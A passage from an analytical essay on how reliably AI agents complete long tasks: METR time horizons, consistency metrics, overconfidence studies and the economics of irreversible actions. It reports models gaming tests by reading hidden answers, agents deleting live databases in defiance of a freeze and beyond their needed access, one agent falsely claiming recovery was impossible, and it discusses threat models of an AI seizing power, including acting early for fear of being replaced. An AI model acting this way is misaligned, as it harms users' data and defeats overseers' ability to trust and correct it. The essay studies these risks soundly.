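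This also counts against the simplest reading of Ord's model. If all two-hour tasks carried the same risk per minute, six runs at even odds would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. The model can still hold if the risk per minute varies from task to task. Averaging over low-risk and high-risk tasks produces a curve that drops quickly at first and then flattens, as METR's curve for GPT-5 does, because the long tasks that still succeed are mostly the low-risk ones.

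For someone assigning a task, the 50% therefore mostly reflects uncertainty about which third the task belongs to. They can find out by first testing the agent on very similar tasks, but a novel task may have none. Retries also work better when the agent learns from the failure, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, than when it starts over without using what happened.

### Succeeding every time

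τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, made consistency part of the score. An agent deals with a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, has to follow the company's written rules, and can look up or change records. A program then checks whether the database has ended up as it should. The test's makers introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all $k$ tries at a task. (Pass@k, by contrast, is the chance that at least one try succeeds.) If $c$ of $n$ runs succeed, the estimate for one task is

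$$\text{pass}^k\approx\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and the score is the average over tasks. For example, an agent that gets five runs out of six right on a task has a 50% chance of three successes in a row by this estimate.

When τ-bench came out, GPT-4o solved fewer than half of its tasks on average, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. Much newer models also fail some of the time on tasks they can do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, looked at 19 software tasks that METR estimates would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time but only four reliably. The success rate of a single first attempt falls somewhere between those two figures, since the first is close to what someone gets by keeping the best of several runs, and the second is what they get if every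 run has to work.

### Up to a working week

In March 2025, METR found that the longest 50% horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or a little over four months. The new tasks also changed the scores of models METR had already tested. GPT-5's horizon, for example, rose from 138 minutes to 214.

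This suite also soon became too easy to measure the best models reliably. In February, Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

METR therefore added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

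The trend in time horizons is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If the human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. METR also leaves out failed human attempts, and counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

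The data are weakest for long tasks. In the January suite, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In a research note, METR judges that four out of five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. Estimates for the longest-rated tasks are also more likely to be too high, because some tasks may be rated that long only through error. Correcting for this might lower the best models' 50% horizons by around 30%, although METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

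Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which is whether "ten times longer" means the same thing everywhere on the scale. In one of their models, they replaced METR's straight line between log task length and difficulty with a flexible curve:

$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the ability of AI model $j$, and $f$ converts human time into difficulty for AI. The shape of $f$ is fitted to the data, with the single constraint that longer tasks can't count as easier. The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both appear as tenfold increases on METR's chart.

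The correction mostly affects models from the GPT-4 era, and the curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that nobody knows what $f$ looks like for tasks longer than those in the old suite, and that it could turn flat or steep again. If it is flat between one day and one week, the latest doublings would mean less than they seem to.

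Cotra gives another reason why a horizon of weeks may not be comparable to a horizon of hours. Few year-long tasks seem to be a single piece of work in the way that an hour-long bug fix is. Most month-long software projects break down into pieces that several people can work on at once, so agents that reliably finished each piece could make progress on the whole. But dividing a project cleanly is also difficult, and Cotra suggests that for a six-month project it might itself be a two-month task.

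### Passing the test without doing the task

In June 2026, METR could not get a robust estimate of the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated too often. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method that the task forbids. In one case, the model used exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) reported a higher rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any other public model it had run in the same harness.

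*OpenAI曝作弊门！GPT-5.6创史上最高作弊率* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, gives the estimates as 11.3 hours and 270 hours. Presumably the lower one counts runs with cheating as failures and the higher one counts them as successes. The confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

Cheating inflates a score, but it is also a failure that a user may not notice. A program that passes its tests because the agent read them looks at first like one that works. METR has several people review suspicious runs before settling on a score, which is more checking than most delegated work gets. METR also thinks the prompts in a harness can affect how much a model cheats, so the rate in ordinary use may be quite different.

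### Work that is hard to check

A program can score the answers to most of METR's tasks, which makes the tasks easier to use for both testing and training, since reinforcement learning needs a score. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mainly of programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

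The November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models graded philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models graded arguments worse than people did.

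Models have also improved at designing evaluations. A year ago METR rated their designs "clearly below the bar", and it now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

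Slow feedback hampers the attempt itself as well as training. An agent can test a program while writing it, but an agent designing an evaluation may not learn whether the design is good until researchers have used it, perhaps weeks later. Without feedback, as in the slot-machine experiments, an agent can't adapt. First attempts should therefore be weakest on long tasks with slow or unclear feedback. METR's results are consistent with this, though they cover only a few kinds of task.

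### Agents at work

Companies have begun to publish how their own agents do on real jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from 18 November, estimates how often coding agents finish the research tasks that its staff give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the share that agents completed without human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
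|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended more on the type of work than on its length. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development.

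METR's chart implies much higher figures than these. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would complete a three-hour task almost nine times in ten if its success rate fell with task length as steeply as GPT-5's. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite.

METR's formula allows a rough comparison. If the two rows represent tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the logarithmic midpoints of their bands, the agents' 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. Its doubling time would then be about five months, somewhat longer than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon would have risen only from 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures could easily be wrong by a large factor, because each curve is fitted to only two points and these figures lie far below the shortest tasks in the table.

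An agent that didn't complete a task unaided may still have succeeded after a researcher added one sentence of clarification. In an earlier post, from September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with finishing only a third of half-day tasks alone, because an intern also gets help. The choice of tasks could bias the figures in either direction. Researchers probably don't delegate tasks they expect an agent to get wrong, but they may delegate harder tasks as agents improve.

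Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the newest, on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Two of the six, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, have the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. This result can't be converted into a time horizon, but it is good evidence that high benchmark scores don't guarantee work that an employer would accept.

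### Whether benchmarks overstate real horizons

People often read METR's chart as a forecast for whole jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that posts sharing it tend to imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. The writer Ramez Naam uses the new company data to argue that the chart is badly misleading.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons at 80% success. With the models matched, these horizons were still 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models as of 1 September, the same method gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes that METR's formula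 gives for the company's published success rates.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than one would expect from the benchmarks. Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messy. METR says much the same about its own tasks. Agents did worse on the messier tasks in its original study, and in later work their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the result as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

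Naam's essay lists three objections, one of which is that ECI may not be the ideal measure. Converting ECI, which isn't in hours, to a horizon in hours does add a step where errors can enter.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic is far ahead. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic hasn't released comparable data. Such a lead might account for part of the 133-fold gap, which involves the best models from any company, but not for the 33-fold gap between matched models.

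The most serious objection is that some tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, and no amount of skill will help. If one real task in five is like this, no agent can succeed more than 80% of the time, and its 80% horizon will be close to zero however good it becomes. Impossible tasks affect the 50% horizon much less. At that rate, an agent that completes 46% of all tasks completes about 58% of the possible ones. This could also explain why the 80% horizon has barely grown at OpenAI while the 50% horizon has more than doubled.

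METR's hours and OpenAI's may also differ. METR times people who are new to a project, such as contractors, and says that its two-hour tasks might take less time for someone who knows the code. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a task that takes them two hours might take a contractor six, and METR would call it a six-hour task. That difference alone would reduce Naam's ratios to a third of their size.

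Naam is right that nobody should read the hours on METR's chart as hours of office work, and METR agrees. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the largest ratios depend on the 80% success level, where a few impossible tasks affect the result most.

### How new the tasks are

METR keeps most of its tasks private, so a model is unlikely to have seen their solutions. About 15% are public, with a request not to train on them. When METR left out the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by less than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. The drop came almost entirely from a few machine learning optimisation problems, a type of task Opus 4.6 is generally good at, so METR suspects that it is mostly noise from a small number of tasks.

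The kinds of task, such as writing a function to a specification or training a classifier, are much less new, and developers have good reason to train their models on them. In the terms used earlier, most of the tasks are probably new instances or new combinations. A horizon of a week on these tasks doesn't imply the same horizon on tasks unlike them. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

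In some fields, the time a task takes people may not be a useful measure of its difficulty for models. When METR repeated its analysis on questions about videos, it found little relation between how long a question took people and whether models got it right. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study that found a similarly weak relation across a broad range of paid work. Task length may predict success well in software partly because software tasks are alike in other ways.

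### Records that would settle it

Companies that delegate thousands of tasks to agents could answer most of these questions with better records. They would randomly sample tasks that employees were about to do, whether or not anyone planned to delegate them. Before work began, someone would write down how long each task should take, how quickly mistakes would show up, and how closely it resembled earlier work at the company. An agent would then attempt each task once without help.

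Employees would do a random subset of the same tasks without seeing the agent's work, to show how often people fail and how many tasks are impossible. Reviewers would judge both sets of results without knowing who produced them, and again some months later, when hidden faults might have appeared. The agent would attempt a few tasks ten or twenty times, to separate bad luck from tasks it can't do. The records would also show when each failed run became unrecoverable, to test whether the risk per minute is constant, as Ord's model assumes.

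The most important comparison is between familiar and unfamiliar tasks of the same length. If agents did about equally well on both, broad pretraining would look sufficient, at least for office work. If they did much worse on unfamiliar tasks whatever the feedback, the sceptics would be right that agents are competent only at what they were trained on. If they managed unfamiliar tasks when mistakes showed up quickly but not when feedback was slow, their success on those tasks would depend mostly on their ability to adapt.

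## Whether that is enough for actions that cannot be undone

An agent that finishes half of its tasks can still be useful, because someone can throw away a bad result and ask for another. Nobody can do that after an agent deletes the only copy of a file. How reliable an agent should be before it takes an action that cannot be undone depends on how much there is to gain and to lose.

### The success rate that an irreversible action needs

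Let $G$ be what success would gain, $L$ what failure would lose, and $p$ the chance of success. If doing nothing costs nothing, acting is worth $pG-(1-p)L$ on average, which is more than zero when

$$p>\frac{L}{G+L}$$

If the loss from failure equals the gain from success, the chance of success has to be above 50% for the action to be worth taking. If the loss is 99 times the gain, the chance has to be above 99%. Suppose deleting an old folder would save a company $100 in storage fees, but the folder may hold records that would cost $9,900 to replace. The agent should delete it only if the chance that nobody needs those records is above 99%.

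Many irreversible actions take several steps. If each of ten steps independently succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$). That is enough to justify acting when the loss from failure equals the gain from success, but far too low when the loss is 99 times as large. To reach 99% overall, each step would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time. By METR's curve, even a model with a 50% time horizon of hours has a 99% time horizon of about half a minute.

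Establishing a rate like 99% also takes a lot of evidence. Someone who wants to be 95% confident that an agent succeeds at least 99% of the time needs to see about 300 successes in a row. For an act that will happen only once, those successes have to come from other tasks that resemble it.

The bar is lower when doing nothing is also costly. If inaction would lose $L_0$, the chance of success only has to exceed

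$$\frac{L-L_0}{G+L}$$

If failing would lose 99 times what success would gain, and doing nothing would lose 50 times that gain, the chance of success needed to justify acting falls from 99% to 49%. This is why a surgeon may reasonably try a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die. For the largest losses, people may want a higher chance than either formula requires, because the formulas rely on averages and someone who loses everything can't make up the loss on later attempts.

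### Testing before acting

An agent whose chance of success is below the threshold may be able to run a test first. Suppose moving a company's data to a new system would gain $1,000 if it worked and lose $9,000 if it failed. The agent would need a 90% chance of success to break even. If it has only an 80% chance, going ahead would lose $1,000 on average.

Now suppose the agent can first try the move on a copy of the data. The trial exposes nine out of ten faulty plans, but it also wrongly rejects one sound plan in twenty. If the agent goes ahead only when the trial succeeds, the average result in dollars is

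$$0.8\times0.95\times1000-0.2\times0.1\times9000=580$$

The agent is no more skilled than before, but a plan that passes the trial works about 97% of the time. The trial is worth running if it costs less than $580. Waiting can be valuable for the same reason, if it brings information worth more than the delay costs.

An agent can test an action in a simulation instead of on a copy. In *Coarse Intent, Fine Physics* (2026), an agent could read a model's forecast of its plan's effects before carrying out the plan. Without forecasts, the agent solved 10 of 21 tasks in one run and 12 in another. The best versions with forecasts solved 19 and 21. With so few tasks, only half of the individual comparisons were statistically significant, but every version with forecasts beat the agent without them.

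Agents are much weaker when they have to work out what to test. *EmbodiedLab* (2026) tested seven agents on 35 tasks that required them to learn something by experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded 41.4% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 35.7%, while four of the others succeeded at most 8.6% of the time. On the tasks where the agent also had to decide what to try, how often and when to stop, Opus 5.5 succeeded 30% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 10%.

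### What people could and could not rehearse for the Moon

Apollo 11's landing in July 1969 was a first attempt, but NASA had rehearsed most of it. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface and back. Astronauts and flight controllers also practised the descent in simulators. In one of the last simulations, the controllers saw a computer alarm they did not recognise and wrongly called off the landing. Afterwards they worked out which alarms they could safely ignore, so when similar alarms went off during the real descent, they knew to carry on.

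Nobody could rehearse on the landing site itself, and the rehearsals had not included the field of boulders that Neil Armstrong saw ahead as the lander came down. He was able to fly on to clearer ground because he could steer the lander and it had enough fuel for a detour.

Faults that develop slowly are harder to rehearse for. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter Mars orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. The valve might well have passed a short test on the ground.

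Rehearsing the parts of a task separately can also miss problems that appear only when the parts are combined, as in Gangloff and Hůla's puzzles. An agent that has practised copying a database and practised switching users to a new one may still fail if users add records during the copy.

It often helps to choose a plan that can survive mistakes, as Apollo 11's could because it included spare fuel. If the ten-step plan described above still works after any one failure, its chance of success rises from 60% to 91%, and if it still works after any two, to almost 99%. Most agents would improve their chances much less by trying harder at each step. But these figures assume that the steps fail independently, and one wrong belief, such as a mistake about which database is live, can make all ten fail.

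An agent can also delay the irreversible step. Instead of deleting a table of data, it can rename the table and wait a week to see whether anything stops working. If something does, it can change the name back in a few seconds.

### Whether models know when they are likely to fail

An agent can apply the threshold only if it can estimate its own chance of success reasonably well. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this ability by offering models a series of nine contracts to write short programs, each of which a model could accept or decline. A model earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't, so a contract was worth accepting only if the chance of success was above 50%. The researchers chose tasks so that each model could do about half of them. A model that accepted only the tasks it could do would average about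 50 cents per contract offered, while one that accepted everything would average about zero.

Across 512 such series, every model overestimated its chances of success, even after seeing itself fail on earlier contracts. GPT-4.1 hardly changed how many contracts it accepted and made almost no profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted fewer as the series went on, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half the time. Its profit rose, although it got no better at predicting which tasks it could do. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the losses came from errors in those estimates.

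In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues had ten models work on 499 software repairs and asked for a new estimate after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. In the contract experiment, the researchers had turned off extended reasoning so that the models could not solve the task before giving an estimate, which may have made the results of that experiment worse.

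Later models made similar mistakes on harder work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. Other agents running the same model then estimated each attempt's chance of success. Some read the record of an unfinished attempt, and others reviewed the finished code.

| Model | Actual success | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Estimate three quarters of the way through | Estimate from finished code |
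|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell about as much during attempts that succeeded as during those that failed, so the drop was little help in predicting which attempts would succeed. The reviewers of the finished code were confident again, perhaps because a wrong fix can look as tidy as a right one.

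Estimates of the chance of success made before any work began were no safer to rely on, and Gemini 3 Pro's averaged 99%. If a failure loses nine times what a success gains, a task is worth attempting only when the chance of success is above 90%. An agent that relied on Gemini's estimates would attempt nearly every task but succeed only 22% of the time. Its average loss per task would be almost seven times the gain from a success.

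Overconfidence alone would be easy to correct. If attempts rated 73% likely to succeed do so only 35% of the time, an operator can lower the ratings to match past results. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly concludes that agents' stated confidence can help rank tasks but is too high to use as a probability without such a correction.

But the correction can't help an agent tell its successful attempts from its failed ones. Kaddour and colleagues measured how often a successful attempt received a higher estimate than a failed one, where guessing would score 50%. Estimates made before the work began scored 62% for GPT-5.2-Codex, 64% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% for Gemini 3 Pro. With scores this low, most corrected estimates would lie close to the model's average success rate, and few if any would reach 90%. An agent that followed them would be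 right to turn down almost every high-stakes action, even though many would have worked.

Asking the reviewers to look for bugs made them more realistic. Among failed attempts, the share that they gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. In one example, a reviewer who was asked whether a one-line fix was correct put the chance at 85%, but the fix failed. A reviewer who was asked to find problems noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new information, and put the chance at 25%.

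Stronger models may predict their own success more accurately. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to predict their success on tasks in a computer terminal before starting. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, was 13 to 15 percentage points too optimistic, while two small models were 22 to 41 points too optimistic. On one task, GLM-5.2 and one of the small models both predicted 88% success. GLM-5.2 then succeeded on 26 of 32 tries and the small model on none.

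During a long task, useful warnings of failure tend to come late. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared agents' confidence at the last step with their average confidence over the first 70% of the task. Confidence rose by 15 points when the agent was right and fell by 6 when it was wrong, and this split appeared near the end in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. A warning at that point could stop an agent from submitting a bad answer, but it would come too late to prevent an irreversible step halfway through the task.

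Models' mistakes about their own progress may be part of the cause. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026), eight models reported on their progress and forecast the final result as they worked. They left the forecast unchanged from one report to the next 87.5% of the time, and most of those unchanged forecasts predicted complete success. Their confidence rose after they reported progress, even when the reports were false. When the models changed a forecast, it became much more accurate.

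Training can improve these predictions somewhat. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small agent for stating confidence that matched its results. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. Most of the models in these experiments are well behind the leading models of December 2026, whose estimates may be better.

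### Agents that deleted live data

Agents have already taken destructive actions in real systems. Fortune (2025) describes how a Replit coding agent that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes. The agent then told him that restoring the data would not work, but he tried anyway and got it back.

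Replit responded by separating the databases developers experiment on from the ones customers use, improving its tools for restoring data, and starting work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

The second case, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies and was using the coding tool Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a problem with its login details in a test environment and tried to fix it by deleting stored data that belonged to the live database. This erased the database and its backups in nine seconds, and some rental companies couldn't find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars.

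Railway, which hosted the data, later restored it from separate copies. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The company's website delayed deletions by 48 hours so that people could change their minds, but the agent had used an older route without this delay. The agent also had far more access than its work required. Railway has since added the delay to the older route.

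Neither agent seems to have lacked technical skill. The PocketOS agent stood to gain a working login in a test environment and risked a company's entire customer database, so by the formula above it needed to be almost certain before acting. It could have checked which system the storage belonged to. Afterwards it wrote, "I guessed instead of verifying." Such statements are weak evidence of what caused a mistake, because a model produces them in response to a question and may just write what sounds like a fitting apology. The record of the agent's actions is better evidence, and it doesn't show the check.

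The agents were also wrong about what could be undone. Replit's agent reported that recovery was impossible when it was possible, and the PocketOS agent ran a command that could not be undone. Much of a model's practice may take place where reversibility hardly matters, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where a bad move does little harm and the player can restart a level.

People recovered the data in both cases because other copies existed. A television production may not have been able to recover its work. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season and months of work. We can't tell from these reports how common such accidents are, because nobody publishes how often agents have worked on live systems without one.

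### The dispute over an untried bid for power

Writers on AI risk worry about a much larger one-shot action, an AI system's attempt to take control away from people. No system could practise all of this beforehand, so people disagree about whether a very capable one could succeed on the first attempt.

In 2022, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that AI was unlikely to do well at this task. They expected AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, where someone can judge each piece of work on its own. But they thought its advantage would shrink the further ahead it had to plan.

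One of Barak and Edelman's reasons is that much of the world is chaotic. A better weather model greatly improves tomorrow's forecast but hardly improves the forecast for a day six months away. They expect strategy for a company or a country to be similar, so that beyond some point extra intelligence adds little. They cite Swedish data in which the heads of large companies had scored lower on cognitive tests than doctors but earned about three times as much. This is weak evidence, because pay depends on many things and the differences among people may be tiny compared with the difference between people and a far more capable AI.

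Their argument about training is stronger. Suppose a system is rewarded only at the end of a long series of steps, and each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end. About one run in 170 will get through 100 steps, and about one in 28,500 will get through 200. The system learns very little from the runs that fail. A system learning to run a country also can't go back to an earlier point and try something else, as a chess program can.

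Barak and Edelman also object to comparing a future AI with people as they are now. People opposing it would have AI tools of their own, which could, for example, help them prove that important software is secure. Even if an AI with long-term goals were better at strategy than any person, it might not be much better than people with such tools.

One commenter on their essay pointed out that an AI would need only one long-range strategy that gave it a large advantage, so it isn't enough to show that most would not. Another said that scientists and engineers also follow long-term plans, and gave the example of Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes. The outline was of uncertain value until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

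AI has also changed since 2022, when reinforcement learning had worked mainly in games. Agents can now finish software tasks that take a person about a week. This progress is evidence against a pessimistic reading of the training argument, but not against the argument about chaos, because an agent gets constant feedback while programming but may get almost none for years when carrying out a political strategy.

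Perhaps the most important reply is that a bid for power might not require much long-range strategy. It might consist mostly of shorter tasks, such as hacking, at which Barak and Edelman themselves expect AI to surpass people. They would answer that defenders can use AI for those tasks too. Whether that is enough depends on who has the better systems and whether the defenders can trust theirs.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they think humans would lose control of superhuman AI by default. The chapter on a conflict between AI and humanity is called "We'd Lose", and its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, argues that trying to contain or keep up with such a system would be very risky.

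On this view, a sufficiently capable system would not need to have practised a takeover, because practice is only one source of competence. Armstrong landed on the Moon on his first attempt, and a strong chess program will beat almost anyone from a position it has never seen. A system that understood computers, biology and people far better than we do could rehearse some parts of its plan, simulate other parts and prepare alternatives in case something failed, as human engineers can when they are unable to practise the whole task.

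Yudkowsky and Soares think people have the harder one-shot task. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* quotes their argument that developers must align an AI, meaning give it acceptable goals, before it is powerful enough to kill them. The alignment must then hold in the new conditions once the AI is that powerful. As with Mars Observer, some faults may appear only when it is too late to fix them.

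These two claims are in some tension, since the AI would face the same difficulties that make a first attempt hard for engineers. It could not fully rehearse how governments, companies and armies would react, and a partial rehearsal might expose it. The claims are compatible if the AI is so much more capable than people that it can overcome difficulties that defeat them. It might also be able to choose when to act, while its developers might not know that the moment had come. But the argument then depends on how much more capable the AI is, which the experiments on today's models can't measure.

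Critics have also questioned whether people get only one try. A comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects to learn a lot about alignment "from experiments and trial and error" before the critical attempt. *Contra Collier on IABIED* responds to the reviewer Collier's argument that continuous progress would give people more than one chance. *A non-review* accepts that people may be able to learn from failed attempts, but argues that an AI with a 95% chance of success would still put them in a significantly new situation.

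Other reviewers disagree about how much the book establishes. Lawfare's review treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The Argument's reviewer, who accepts about half of the book's case, says that the book at least defends at length its premise that the AI could destroy humanity, unlike some of its other premises.

### Being able to succeed and being willing to try

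An AI that could take power might never try, because its goals might give it no reason to. An AI might also try despite having little chance of success. *A non-review* gives the example of an AI that has a 10% chance of taking over and tries anyway because it expects more powerful AIs to appear later.

The earlier formula shows how this could be a reasonable gamble for the AI. If it would gain as much from success as it would lose from failure, and would lose nothing by waiting, it needs a chance of success above 50%. If it expects to lose 80% as much by waiting as by failing, perhaps because a rival will replace it, the threshold falls to 10%, so a system can become more willing to act without becoming more capable.

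Overconfidence would have a similar effect, since a system that overestimates its chances will try too early and fail more often. Barkan and colleagues think poor self-knowledge limits some of the risks from current models, but they warn that calibration could improve quickly. The PocketOS deletion is a small example of an agent acting without knowing enough to act well. A failed bid for power could do far more damage, but it might also warn people while they could still respond.
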